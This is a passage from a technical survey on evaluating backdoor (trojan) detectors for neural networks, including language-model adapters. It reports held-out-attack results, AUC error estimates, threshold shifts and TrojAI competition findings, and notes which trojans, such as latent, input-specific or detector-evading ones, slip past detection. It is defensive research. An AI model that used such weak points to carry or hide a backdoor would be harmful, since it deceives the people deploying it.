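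Researchers who look for hardware trojans, which are malicious circuits hidden in a chip design, face a similar choice. *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) uses 30 circuits from five families. One protocol holds out a single circuit at a time, which can leave closely related circuits in the training set, and a stricter one holds out a whole family. Even with single circuits held out, the F1 score was 0.06 out of 1 on eight circuits from four of the families, a failure that an average over all the circuits could have hidden. The researchers still conclude that their features capture trojans within a fixed architecture.

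An attack that appears after the designers have fixed their detector is a particularly good test, because they can't have tuned the detector to it. Xu and colleagues point out that this was true of the attack that stays dormant until the buyer fine-tunes the model. *PerSpectron* (2026), which detects attacks on computer processors, reports catching 94% of cases of CacheOut, an attack disclosed after the designers had identified the features that matter. But CacheOut reads from a processor buffer that was already among those features, so a newer attack isn't always very different from earlier ones.

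### Holding out combinations

A detector may handle a new attack and a new architecture separately but fail when a model has both. Testing for this takes four groups of models:

| | Seen architecture | Unseen architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Seen attack family | New ResNets with patch trojans | MobileNets with patch trojans |
| Unseen attack family | ResNets with warping trojans | MobileNets with warping trojans |

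For the bottom-right group, the defender should remove every warping attack and every MobileNet from the population. Removing only the MobileNets with warping trojans gives a weaker test, because the meta-classifier would still train on warping in other networks and on MobileNets with other trojans.

Yang and colleagues ran a test of this kind with striped, warping and color-depth triggers, none of which were in their population. They put the results for seen and unseen architectures side by side, which readers need to interpret either. An AUC of 0.75 on an unseen architecture is a large loss if the detector scored 0.98 on the seen ones, but if it scored 0.77 on those, the task is probably just hard. These tests reuse the clean models from the main experiments, which is a weakness because an unusual set could shift several results at once.

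### Keeping held-out models out of every decision

The defender should also choose the number of queries, the length of training and the threshold without using the held-out models. MNTD's separate validation models can be used for all three choices. *PerSpectron* removes every sample of the test attacks before both training and model selection.

A defender who wants settings that generalize can hold out a second attack family for validation. For example, the defender could train on patches and blends, choose the settings that work best on stripes, and then test once on warping.

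Choosing a detector by its test score can make a useless one look good. Suppose a defender tests 20 detectors that all guess at random on 16 clean and 16 trojaned models, and keeps the one with the highest AUC. If the detectors' errors are independent, that highest AUC will be about 0.69 on average.

### How uncertain an AUC is

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a formula for the standard error of an AUC. For an AUC of $A$ measured on $n_1$ trojaned and $n_0$ clean models, it is

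$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_1-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_0-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_1 n_0}}.$$

Here $Q_1$ is the probability that two random trojaned models both score above one random clean model, and $Q_2$ is the probability that one random trojaned model scores above two random clean ones. A common approximation takes both from the AUC itself:

$$Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}.$$

When Xu and colleagues tested MNTD on unseen architectures, they used 16 clean and 16 trojaned models for each, and the lowest AUC was 0.81. That gives $Q_1 = 0.681$, $Q_2 = 0.725$ and $A^2 = 0.656$, so

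$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.154 + 15\times 0.025 + 15\times 0.069}{256}} \approx 0.078.$$

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 0.66 to 0.96, so the detector could be mediocre or excellent on that architecture. Two architectures tested this way would need AUCs about 0.2 apart for the difference to be clearly more than chance. Narrowing the interval to 0.05 either way would take about 144 models of each kind, or 288 in total, which is the size of TrojAI's Round 4 test set.

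The formula covers only the choice of models under test. Results also vary with the reference population and the meta-classifier's random start, so Yang and colleagues average five runs. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading a single run can be. It studies detectors of jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to produce content it would normally refuse. One detector compares each prompt with a set of reference prompts, and it was run with 50 random seeds that changed this set, among other things. The seed in the detector's public release ranked first by average AUC on three language models and second on the fourth.

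Adding test models from one attack family doesn't reduce the uncertainty about other families. A thousand models with warping trojans would give a precise AUC for warping, but they would still represent only one unseen attack.

### When scores shift on new models

AUC measures how well a detector ranks models, but a buyer has to act on a threshold. Suppose the scores of clean models follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and those of trojaned models follow the same distribution 3 units higher. The defender sets the threshold to flag 5% of clean validation models. On an unseen architecture, every score then moves by the same amount:

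| Shift in all scores | AUC | Clean models flagged | Trojaned models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 5% | 91% |
| Up by 1 | 0.98 | 26% | 99% |
| Down by 2 | 0.98 | 0.01% | 26% |

The AUC stays the same, yet the detector becomes nearly useless at its threshold in the last row.

ArcGen's results may show such shifts. For patch trojans in CIFAR-10 models, its AUCs on six architectures average 0.88, but its AUC on all the models together is 0.80. Combining the models adds comparisons between architectures, which are more often wrong if score levels differ by architecture. The gap doesn't appear for blended triggers on traffic signs, where the figures are 0.89 and 0.90. Yang and colleagues report no detection rates at a fixed threshold, so the practical effect is unknown.

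Tehabsim and colleagues measured the effect directly for jailbreaks. They used a curated collection to set thresholds that should flag 5% of harmless prompts. At those thresholds, one detector flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of prompts from real users, depending on the language model.

Resetting the thresholds on real prompts reduced the false alarms but showed that detection can depend heavily on the exact threshold. On one language model, the detector had an AUC of 0.918 for one family of attacks yet caught only 0.2% of them, because most scored above most harmless prompts but just below the threshold. On another language model, it caught 11% of this family at a false-alarm rate of 5.4% and 100% at 7.6%. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the detection rate for each attack family at a fixed false-alarm rate, along with the false-alarm rate measured on realistic new data,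 and this advice also suits trojan detectors.

A new threshold can sometimes repair the damage. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), which deals with laser-based object detection, explains that a threshold chosen under the new conditions compensates for shifted scores but not for weaker separation. For trojans, setting a new threshold requires clean models of the new architecture, so that architecture is no longer fully unseen. It also requires many clean models, since with only 16, one false alarm is a rate of 6%. Even with 200 calibration prompts, Tehabsim and colleagues estimate that chance alone could turn an intended 5% false-alarm rate into about 9%.

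### How many alarms are correct

Test sets are usually about half trojaned, but the models a buyer checks probably aren't. If 1% of 10,000 models are trojaned, a detector that catches 90% of trojaned models and flags 5% of clean ones will raise 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so only about 15% of its alarms will be correct.

An alarm still raises the chance of a trojan from 1% to 15%, which can justify a slower check such as trigger inversion. But rejecting every flagged model would discard more than five clean models for each trojaned one. If the scores shift up by 1, as in the table above, fewer than 4% of alarms are correct.

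For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9%. To show with 95% confidence that a detector's rate is that low, the defender would need to test about 330 clean models without a false alarm.

AUC can't replace this calculation. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) shows that AUC is equivalent to accuracy averaged over a range of class balances, but the detector's scores determine that range, which may give little weight to the 1% that the buyer expects. Ignoring base rates is a familiar mistake in security research, and 77% of the 49 security researchers surveyed for *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) agreed that it happens frequently.

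### TrojAI's study of overfitting

A TrojAI team could overfit its detector to the public training models or, through repeated submissions, to the hidden test models. To check for both, the test team ran successive Round 4 submissions on the training, test and holdout sets and compared the cross-entropy loss on each. Overfitting to the training models would be indicated by a much lower loss on the training set than on the other two, and overfitting to the test models by a much lower loss on the test set than on the holdout set.

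Reese and colleagues found overfitting to the training models but not to the leaderboard. The clearest case was the team mentioned earlier, whose early submissions did well only on the training models. Its next submission overfitted less and met the round's target. Another team's final submission also did worse on the training models and better on the other two sets, while a third team never came close to the target. The published graphs cover only these three teams, so others may have overfitted to the leaderboard.

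An earlier check, after Round 1, had a similar result. NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) lists the holdout results of the five submissions that had met the target cross-entropy of below 0.3465 on the test set. Three met it again, with losses of 0.22 to 0.28, and two missed it, at 0.40 and 0.41. NIST concluded that the teams collectively had not overfitted the test set. The two misses are weak evidence against this, since the 95% intervals for both include the target. Submissions selected for passing a threshold also tend to do somewhat worse on new data, because some of them passed partly by luck.

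All three sets came from one collection of models, so even the holdout set couldn't show whether a detector would fail on an unseen attack. To test detectors on less familiar models, the test team had to run them on other rounds.

### Why TrojAI moved from cross-entropy to AUC

The cross-entropy loss for each model is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the detector gave to the correct answer. If the detector gives a clean model a 90% chance of being trojaned, the loss is 2.3. At 99.9% the loss is 6.9, and at 100% it is infinite. The Round 1 target of 0.3465 was half the loss from answering 50% every time.

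Suppose a detector judges 100 models with 99.9% confidence and gets 95 right. Its average loss is 0.346, which barely meets the target. If the team clips all probabilities to between 5% and 95%, the loss falls to 0.199, although every verdict and the order of the scores stay the same. Reese and colleagues report that teams quickly learned to do this. The program switched to AUC because it wanted to measure how well detectors separate trojaned models from clean ones, not how well teams adjust probabilities.

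AUC suits that purpose, but the switch also removed a penalty for shifted scores. If a detector gives every model of a new architecture a high probability of being trojaned, its AUC may not change, but its cross-entropy on the clean models will rise sharply. A defender can still detect such a shift by reporting both measures on the held-out models.

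## Results on unseen triggers and attack methods

Query-based detectors have scored well on several attacks missing from their reference populations, as long as the tested model had a familiar architecture. But many of those attacks differ from the training attacks in only one respect. In the tests with triggers least like those in the reference populations, the trojaned models were also trained differently from the clean ones.

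### MNTD's tests on new shapes, goals and insertion methods

In the earliest of these tests, Xu and colleagues trained MNTD on its usual population, in which every trojan is a random patch or a full-image blend that sends all inputs to one target label. They then trained 256 new trojaned models for each attack they tested and checked that the trojans worked.

They first varied the trigger's shape, using five masks filled with new random pixel values for each model. The table gives the AUCs as percentages and includes the two kinds of trigger from the population for comparison.

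| Trigger | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Small patch (seen) | 99.77% | 91.95% |
| Full-image blend (seen) | 99.99% | 95.45% |
| Apple | 96.73% | 89.38% |
| Corners | 98.74% | 93.09% |
| Diagonal | 99.80% | 97.57% |
| Heart | 99.01% | 93.82% |
| Watermark | 99.93% | 97.32% |

On photographs, MNTD did better on four of the five new trigger shapes than on the patches it had trained on. Its AUC on the fifth, an apple, was 2.6 points lower than on the patches. That difference could be chance, because an AUC of 92% measured on 256 models of each kind has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The apple's 3-point drop on digits is too large to be chance, but it is small.

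The new shapes are larger than the patches in the population but smaller than the full-image triggers, which a fifth of the trojaned reference models have. The meta-classifier was therefore trained on both smaller and larger triggers. Only the mask is new, so this is the mildest test.

The all-to-all test changed the label rule so that the trigger shifted each input to the next class. For digits, the trigger was a four-pixel mark in the bottom right corner. For photographs and electricity records, Xu and colleagues kept their ordinary patch settings. MNTD's AUC was 99.95% on digits, 98.62% on photographs and 100% on electricity records, which have only two classes, so the trojan swaps them. Xu and colleagues left out voice commands and movie reviews because the attack rarely worked on them.

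On photographs, MNTD detected all-to-all trojans more easily than the single-target patches in its own population (98.62% against 91.95%). This may be because combining the trigger with the true class changes the network more than learning a single shortcut does. Neural Cleanse scored 52.34% on the same task because it searches for a pattern that leads to one label. MNTD scored 70.38% when trained only on clean models, so labeled trojaned examples helped a great deal, even though none of them followed the all-to-all rule.

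Two more tests changed how the trojan gets into the network. The parameter attack retrains an already trained model on inputs reconstructed from it. In the latent attack, the attacker includes the buyer's future task in the training, inserts the trojan and then removes the traces of that task. The trojan then stays dormant until the buyer fine-tunes the model. In both attacks, the attacker picks the trigger's shape and location, and an algorithm computes its pixel values.

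| Attack | What differs from the population | MNTD's AUC, digits | MNTD's AUC, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| New shapes | Trigger mask | 96.73% to 99.93% | 89.38% to 97.57% |
| All-to-all | Label rule | 99.95% | 98.62% |
| Parameter | Insertion method, computed pixels | 99.99% | 98.87% |
| Latent | Insertion method, computed pixels | 99.07% | 92.78% |

The result for latent trojans applies to trojans that are already active, because Xu and colleagues fine-tuned both the reference models and the models under test for the buyer's task before running the detector. It does not cover a buyer who checks a model on delivery, when a latent trojan would still be dormant.

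For the parameter attack, MNTD may have detected either the trojan or the retraining. Testing it on sham models, retrained on the same kind of reconstructed inputs but without a trojan, would show which.

All the trojans in the table respond to a fixed pattern that works on any image. A meta-classifier that recognizes networks with an unusually strong response to some added pattern could catch them all. The tests are good evidence that such a detector tolerates changes in the trigger's shape, the label rule or the insertion method when only one of these changes at a time, but they don't cover triggers without a fixed pattern.

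### Ten triggers for training and ten for testing

The population for ULPs had much less variety. Kolouri and colleagues made 20 triggers, each 5 by 5 pixels, or 7 by 7 for Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. They used ten of the triggers in the training models and the other ten in the test models. For traffic signs and Tiny-ImageNet, they also used different pairs of source and target classes in the training and test models, so memorizing that stop signs turn into speed-limit signs, for example, would not have helped the detector.

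With ten queries, ULPs reached these AUCs on the unseen triggers:

| Task | Network | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | VGG-like | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | VGG-like | 1.00 |
| Traffic signs | VGG-like | 0.90 |
| Traffic signs | ResNet-like | 0.96 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-like | 0.92 |

These results suggest that a detector can recognize new patches after training on only ten, if all the patches are the same size. But Kolouri and colleagues don't report an AUC for the ten training triggers, so their results don't show how much the AUC fell when the triggers changed.

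Changing the trigger size did make detection worse. Kolouri and colleagues trained ULPs with five queries on traffic-sign models with 7-by-7 triggers and tested them on models with 5-by-5 triggers. The AUC was 0.83, and 0.80 in the reverse direction. When the sizes matched, five queries gave 0.88 on the VGG-like network and 0.96 on the ResNet-like one, so the two-pixel change in width lowered AUC by somewhere between 0.05 and 0.16. Jumbo learning guards against this simply by drawing the size of each patch at random.

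The strength of the trojan mattered less. On digits, Kolouri and colleagues reduced the ratio of poisoned to clean training images from 50% to 1%. Detection with five ULPs stayed above 95% throughout, while detection with random-noise queries fell to almost 60%.

### Stripes, warping and reduced color depth

In a harder test in 2025, Yang and colleagues trained MNTD, ULPs and ArcGen on models of three architectures trojaned with random patches and blends, then tested them on models trojaned with SIG's stripes, WaNet's warping and BppAttack's reduced color depth. They trained 256 trojaned digit models per architecture for SIG and 64 traffic-sign models per architecture for WaNet and BppAttack.

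The table averages the detectors' AUCs over two seen architectures (SENet18 and ResNet18) and three unseen ones (MobileNetV2, ShuffleNetV2 and EfficientNetB0). The patch and blend rows come from the same paper's main experiments and show how the detectors did on attacks included in the reference population.

| Task | Attack | MNTD, seen | MNTD, unseen | ULPs, seen | ULPs, unseen | ArcGen, seen | ArcGen, unseen |
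|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Patch | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Digits | Blend | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Digits | Stripes (new) | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Signs | Patch | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Signs | Blend | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Signs | Warping (new) | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
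| Signs | Color depth (new) | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.81 |

MNTD's AUC for warping on unseen architectures is only 0.69, but the other results suggest that the architecture is responsible rather than the warping. For patches in sign models, MNTD's AUC is 0.88. Changing only the attack to warping raises it to 1.00, while changing only the architecture lowers it to 0.53. ArcGen shows the same pattern with a smaller loss. On the seen architectures, a new attack clearly lowers the score only for ULPs, from 0.93 on blends to 0.80 on stripes.

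The AUCs of MNTD and ArcGen for SIG's striped triggers differ from those for blended triggers by less than 0.015 on each of the five architectures. This is expected, because a striped overlay nearly fits the trigger equation used in jumbo learning. SIG is therefore barely a new attack for these detectors, and a good score on it is weak evidence of how well they detect unfamiliar attacks.

MNTD scored high on warping and color reduction even though neither fits the equation, and it did better on both than on the patches and blends it had trained on. Perhaps a trojan that responds to a faint distortion of the whole picture changes a network more than a patch trojan does. But both attacks also use unusual training procedures. WaNet adds correctly labeled near-triggers, and BppAttack uses adversarial training and contrastive learning (which pulls images of one class together inside the network).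 The clean models came from the main experiments and were trained without any of this, so MNTD may have told trojaned models from clean ones by their training procedures rather than by the trojans.

Here too, sham models trained on the same warped images could distinguish these explanations.

Yang and colleagues' results support the claim that ArcGen keeps more of its accuracy than MNTD on unseen architectures, which is narrower than their conclusion that ArcGen works even when the defender knows nothing about the attack. On seen architectures, MNTD matched ArcGen on stripes and slightly beat it on warping. Individual results on unseen architectures are also imprecise, because with 64 trojaned models, an AUC near 0.6 has a standard error of at least 0.04.

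### Adapters for language models

The clearest failures to transfer between attacks come from a weight-based detector. *PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) introduces a population of 13,300 clean and trojaned adapters for language models, covering several tasks, base models and adapter training methods. Its meta-classifier takes the adapter's weight updates from every attention layer as input. When the training and test adapters carry the same kind of trojan, the meta-classifier's accuracy is at least 98% in nearly every setting.

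Sun and colleagues then trained the meta-classifier on one attack at a time and tested it on the others. The models sort news articles by topic, and the trojan makes them output "World" when the trigger is present. Depending on the attack, the trigger is a fixed sentence, a rare word such as "cf", a particular sentence structure, or a rewrite in biblical style. Each table cell gives the AUC, with the accuracy in parentheses.

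| Trained on | Fixed sentence | Rare word | Sentence structure | Biblical style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | 0.996 (98%) | 0.851 (54%) | 0.892 (54%) | 0.965 (64%) |
| Rare word | 0.670 (50%) | 1.000 (100%) | 0.722 (50%) | 0.662 (50%) |
| Sentence structure | 0.845 (61%) | 0.828 (57%) | 0.998 (99%) | 0.986 (95%) |
| Biblical style | 0.718 (50%) | 0.795 (50%) | 0.849 (50%) | 1.000 (100%) |

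Over the 12 combinations with an unseen attack, the AUC averaged 0.82 but the accuracy only 57%. The detector often ranked trojaned adapters above clean ones, but its threshold was in the wrong place, so resetting the threshold could recover part of the lost accuracy.

Transfer between two attacks also depends on which one the detector is trained on. A detector trained on sentence-structure trojans reached 95% accuracy on biblical-style trojans, but training on biblical style gave only 50% on sentence structure. Similarity between two attacks is therefore not enough to predict transfer. The rare-word attack was the worst one to train on, possibly because a detector can recognize it from a narrow clue that the other trojans lack.

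When Sun and colleagues broadened the training population to three attacks and tested on the fourth, accuracy rose to between 90% and 95%, with AUCs from 0.922 to 0.993. They also added a contrastive loss and averaged the parameters of three trained classifiers, so the published comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the extra attacks.

### A rerun on many attacks at once

A detector that finds most trojans from a wide range of attacks is still of little use if it flags too many clean models. In *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) reran seven published detectors on 210 clean and 1,200 trojaned image classifiers. The attacks included patches, blends, warping, color reduction and triggers computed separately for each image. One of the detectors was BARBIE, which measures how well clean and trojaned behavior separate in the later part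 of a network and uses example models to set its limits for normal behavior.

BARBIE caught 88% of the trojaned models, the highest rate of the seven, but it also flagged 59% of the clean ones. Its false-alarm rate was 15% on digit models and above 60% on the other three datasets. If one model in a hundred were trojaned, about 1.5% of the models BARBIE flagged would be trojaned.

Yu and colleagues suggest that their clean models were too varied for BARBIE's limits because they had trained each one from scratch with a different random initialization. If so, the clean models contributed more to the problem than the new attacks did. A defender who only adds more attacks to a reference population can miss this, since the population also needs varied clean models. The rerun didn't include MNTD, ULPs or any other meta-classifier trained on labeled trojaned models, so it doesn't show how they would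 perform on the same attacks.

Yu and colleagues' own detector, DFBScanner, uses only the parameters of a network's last layer. It caught 97% of the trojaned models and flagged about 1% of the clean ones. On a larger set of 4,320 trojaned and 382 clean models, the detection rate was the same but the false-alarm rate was about 4%. Yu and colleagues had chosen the detector's features and thresholds using 864 other trojaned models, so these figures don't show how well it detects attacks missing from those 864 models.

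### Whether different attacks leave a shared trace

MNTD could detect unfamiliar trojans if all trojans changed a network's outputs in some common way. Kolouri and colleagues propose a version of this idea for ULPs, in which a trojaned network uses the trigger as a key feature of the target class and responds to it almost anywhere in the image. Tuning fills each query with many trigger-like patterns, so there is a good chance that one will set off the response.

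This explanation fits the results on patches and new shapes, but it fits warping poorly because a warp has no pattern of its own that a query could contain. If MNTD detected the warping trojans themselves, and not differences in how the models were trained, it must have used some other sign of the trojan.

Yu and colleagues' analysis of the last layer shows what trojans have in common, and what they don't. Let $\phi(x)$ be the list of features that the earlier layers compute from an image $x$. The last layer gives class $j$ the score $w_j\cdot\phi(x) + b_j$, where $w_j$ is a list of weights and $b_j$ a constant called the bias. Suppose that the trigger changes the features by $\delta$. The network then outputs the target label $y_t$ if, for every other class $j$,

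$$(w_{y_t}-w_j)\cdot\phi(x) \;+\; (w_{y_t}-w_j)\cdot\delta \;+\; (b_{y_t}-b_j) \;>\; 0.$$

The first part is negative for an ordinary image of class $j$, so the other two parts have to outweigh it. Every trojan with a single target label must satisfy this condition, and it can do so through a stronger response to $\delta$, a higher bias for the target, or both.

Yu and colleagues found that trojans changed the target class's parameters in different ways. A blend trojan raised the target's bias in a ResNet18, but in a GoogleNet it gave the target class the largest weights. BppAttack trojans in a PreactResNet18 stretched the lower end of the weight distribution without noticeably raising the target's average weight. An older detector that relies on the average weight alone detected only 64% of the trojaned models in the rerun.

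The formula also helps explain when queries will detect a trojan. If the bias of the target class increases by 1 and nothing else changes, the odds of that class against any other rise by a factor of about 2.7 on every input, including queries that look nothing like the trigger. If the trojan works through $\delta$ instead, a query reveals it only if the query produces some of the same features as the trigger.

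Some trojans are much harder for a query-based detector to catch than the ones in these tests. If a trigger works only on stop signs, a query would need to resemble both the trigger and a stop sign. The one-source trojans in the ULPs experiments are a weaker test of this, because the network might have learned to respond to the trigger on any image. Triggers computed for each input could be harder still. *DISTIL* (Mirzaei, 2025) lists both Input-Aware and BppAttack as attacks with such triggers, but BppAttack applies one rounding rule to every image. An Input-Aware trigger made for one image should fail on others, so a query that combines many triggers has little chance of activating the trojan. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues tested Input-Aware.

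Some trojans leave a clear trace in the weights but no usable one in the outputs, as in the final round of the 2022 evasion competition. Sun and colleagues found a similar contrast in adapters that make a language model write toxic text. MNTD, which used the model's internal representation of the queries it was sent, had an AUC of 0.510, compared with 1.000 for their own detector, which used the weights. MNTD had reached 0.937 on adapters for classifying movie reviews, so it could work on a simpler task.

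A detector can even rank unseen adapters in reverse order. Sun and colleagues trained their detector on ordinary LoRA adapters and tested it on adapters made with AdaLoRA, a variant that adjusts the size of each update during training. The AUC was 0.000, which means that every trojaned adapter scored below every clean one. After training on AdaLoRA adapters, the detector's accuracy was 100%, so the trojans had left a clear trace in the weights, but training on LoRA adapters had led the detector to give adapters with that trace lower scores.

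Kolouri and colleagues saw something similar when they trained trojaned models to fool ULPs. The models got past the detector, but their outputs on the queries formed a third group, distinct from those of both clean models and ordinary trojaned ones. A meta-classifier could learn to recognize that group, but only from labeled examples of it.

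## Results on unseen datasets and competition rounds

A defender who doesn't have the vendor's training data must train reference models on other data. Query-based detectors have usually lost little performance when the substitute images show the same classes, and more when the classes are new. The TrojAI competition rounds differed in more than their data, and none of the leading detectors from an early round did well on a later one.

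### The same classes in different pictures

Xu and colleagues trained MNTD's reference models on one dataset and tested the detector on models trained on another. The defender used USPS, a collection of 16-by-16 images of handwritten digits, in place of MNIST and enlarged the images to MNIST's size. CIFAR-10 was replaced with photographs from ten Tiny-ImageNet classes, which the researchers picked by hand to correspond to CIFAR-10's classes, and the photographs were shrunk to CIFAR-10's size.

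| Models under test | Trigger | AUC, reference models from the same dataset | AUC, reference models from the substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Patch | 99.77% | 98.82% |
| MNIST digits | Blended | 99.99% | 99.57% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Patch | 91.95% | 83.41% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Blended | 95.45% | 93.78% |

For patches in digit models, the share of pairs that MNTD ranked in the wrong order rose fivefold, from 0.23% to 1.18%, although the loss looks negligible. For patches in photograph models, it rose from 8% to nearly 17%. With 256 models of each kind, that increase is too large to be due to chance.

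MNTD worked even though the substitute reference models were less accurate on the original task than models trained on the original data. Those trained on USPS classified 82% of MNIST digits correctly, compared with 95% for those trained on MNIST. Those trained on Tiny-ImageNet reached 34% on CIFAR-10, compared with 39%. USPS has 7,291 training images, whereas MNTD usually uses 1,200 MNIST images. If the reference models trained on all of USPS, the extra data may have offset part of the loss from switching datasets.

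Matching the classes kept the task the same. If the third output stood for "bird" in the models under test, it stood for something similar in the reference models. A defender can copy this approach when public images exist for every class in the vendor's model. It won't work for a classifier of, say, one factory's own parts.

### Ten new classes

Yang and colleagues ran a harder test without any such match. They trained MNTD and ArcGen on models for ten ImageNet classes and tested them on models for ten other classes. The test models covered three architectures seen in training and five unseen ones. The table gives the AUCs for patch triggers, averaged over the architectures in each group.

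| Detector and architectures | Same ten classes | Ten other classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNTD, all eight | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| ArcGen, all eight | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| ArcGen, three seen | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| ArcGen, five unseen | 0.86 | 0.78 |

Both detectors' scores dropped by about 0.06 when the classes changed. ArcGen kept its lead of about 0.10, but aligning features across architectures didn't noticeably reduce its drop.

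About nine-tenths of ArcGen's performance loss came from the unseen architectures. A defender who tested the new classes only on seen architectures would have measured a drop of less than 0.02 and concluded that the classes hardly mattered. With new classes, MNTD averaged 0.82 on the seen architectures and 0.66 on the unseen ones.

A single threshold for all architectures would do worse than these averages suggest. When Yang and colleagues pooled the models, ArcGen's AUC fell from 0.84 with the same classes to 0.76 with the new ones, and MNTD's AUC with the new ones was 0.63. For blended triggers with new classes, the averages were 0.81 for ArcGen and 0.69 for MNTD. MNTD's result for one large vision transformer is 0.6366 for both attacks, which may be a copying error, though correcting it would change the averages only slightly.

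The detectors worked even though each position in the feature vector now stood for a different object. Jumbo learning probably helped. It draws the target label uniformly, so across the whole population no output position is more likely to be the target than another, which encourages the meta-classifier to learn signs of a trojan that don't depend on what a class depicts. The queries are a weaker point, because the defender tuned them on networks trained to recognize other objects.

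### A different number of classes

The ImageNet test kept the number of classes at ten because the length of the feature vector depends on the number of classes. With ten queries, a ten-class model gives 100 probabilities, while a 43-class traffic-sign model gives 430. ArcGen's alignment layers also accept feature vectors of only one length.

Cutting the longer vector to 100 entries would discard most of the classes, possibly including the target. Padding a shorter vector with zeros would fit the format, but the values still wouldn't be comparable between models. A network that considers all classes equally likely gives each a probability of 0.1 with ten classes and about 0.023 with 43, so a value that is ordinary in one model would be unusual in the other. Yang and colleagues say that a defender has to retrain the detector for a new number of classes, and they leave the problem open.

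A detector can avoid the format problem by describing each class separately and then combining the descriptions. Sikka, Sur and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions*, do this with a set encoder, a network whose input can be a collection of any size. In a simple set encoder, $a_j$ is the list of measurements for class $j$, $c$ is the number of classes, and the score is

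$$\rho\left(\frac{1}{c}\sum_{j=1}^{c}\phi(a_j)\right),$$

where $\phi$ and $\rho$ are small trained networks. The average has the same length whatever $c$ is, and the order of the classes doesn't affect it.

To get the measurements, Sikka and colleagues run clean images through the model and find the neurons near its output that contribute most to a class the model did not predict. They then gradually increase those neurons' activity and record how quickly accuracy falls. In a trojaned model, some of the neurons found for the target class should encode the trigger, so accuracy should fall faster. They report a gain of about 10% over earlier methods on benchmarks with more than 1,000 models and varied numbers of classes.

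This method needs the model's weights. It accepts models with any number of classes, but it may not be accurate when no model in the reference population has that number. In the simple encoder above, for example, one suspicious class has a tenth of the total influence in a ten-class model but only 1/43 in the 43-class traffic-sign model.

### Detectors run on other rounds' models

Reese and colleagues describe how TrojAI's test team measured transfer between competition rounds. The team ran each detector submitted to image Rounds 2, 3 and 4 (August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021) on the models from all three.

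Round 3 added adversarial training to Round 2's design, and Round 4 changed the triggers. Each trojaned model in Round 4 had one or two triggers, and each trigger made the model assign one target label to images from one source class. Unlike some trojans in Round 2, none attacked every class. Some Round 4 models also had more than 25 classes, the maximum in Round 2.

The test team published the losses as heat maps and described the results in words. The table summarizes those descriptions for the leading teams.

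| Team | Submitted to | On Round 2 | On Round 3 | On Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspecta-PurdueRutgers | Round 2 | Good | Slight transfer | Poor |
| TrinitySRITrojAI | Round 2 | Good | Slight transfer | Slight transfer |
| ARM-UCSD | Round 3 | Poor | Good | Poor |
| TrinitySRITrojAI | Round 3 | A little better than ARM-UCSD | A little worse than ARM-UCSD | A little better than ARM-UCSD |
| Perspecta-PurdueRutgers | Round 3 | Good for several submissions | Good | Poor |
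| TrinitySRITrojAI | Round 4 | Poor | Poor | Good |
| Perspecta-PurdueRutgers | Round 4 | Good for some submissions | Fair for some submissions | Good |

Reese and colleagues count Perspecta-PurdueRutgers's improvement as a success for the program because some of the team's later detectors worked on more rounds. But outside the current round, the team's detectors clearly succeeded only on models from earlier rounds. NIST had already published labeled training models from those rounds, so the team could have developed its detectors on them. Only a test on a later round guarantees that the models were new to the team, and the detectors transferred to later rounds slightly or not at all. A defender faces the same problem, because the models to check may come from attackers who have already seen the published rounds.

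The study measured performance with cross-entropy, which can worsen either because the meta-classifier's scores shifted or because it lost the ability to separate trojaned models from clean ones. A new threshold could correct shifted scores, but not a loss of separation. AUCs for the same runs would show which had happened.

Several properties changed between rounds, so the results can't show whether the triggers, the number of classes or adversarial training caused the losses. Not all the detectors were meta-classifiers. Perspecta-PurdueRutgers included a Purdue University group that worked on trigger inversion for image classifiers, and the SRI group worked on both weight analysis and trigger inversion. The study is good evidence that success in one round is a poor predictor of success in the next, but it doesn't measure how much a particular meta-classifier's performance drops.

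The test team later tried to run older detectors on the image classifiers of Round 11, but the detectors couldn't load the newer models because the PyTorch software library had changed.

### Which models were hard within a round

Reese and colleagues also looked for the properties that made a model hard to classify within its own round. They selected detectors with a cross-entropy below 0.5 and an AUC of at least 0.85, relaxing these limits for a few hard rounds. For each detector, they fitted a decision tree to predict from a model's training records whether the detector would classify that model correctly. They then estimated how much each property contributed to the tree's predictions.

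These are some of the larger differences in the share of correct verdicts:

| Round | Property | Models with it | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, September 2022 | Fewer than 15 classes | 76% | 87% |
| Object detection, February 2023 | Fewer than 6 classes | 73% | 83% |
| Object detection, August 2022 | Trigger that causes a wrong label | 67% | 89% |
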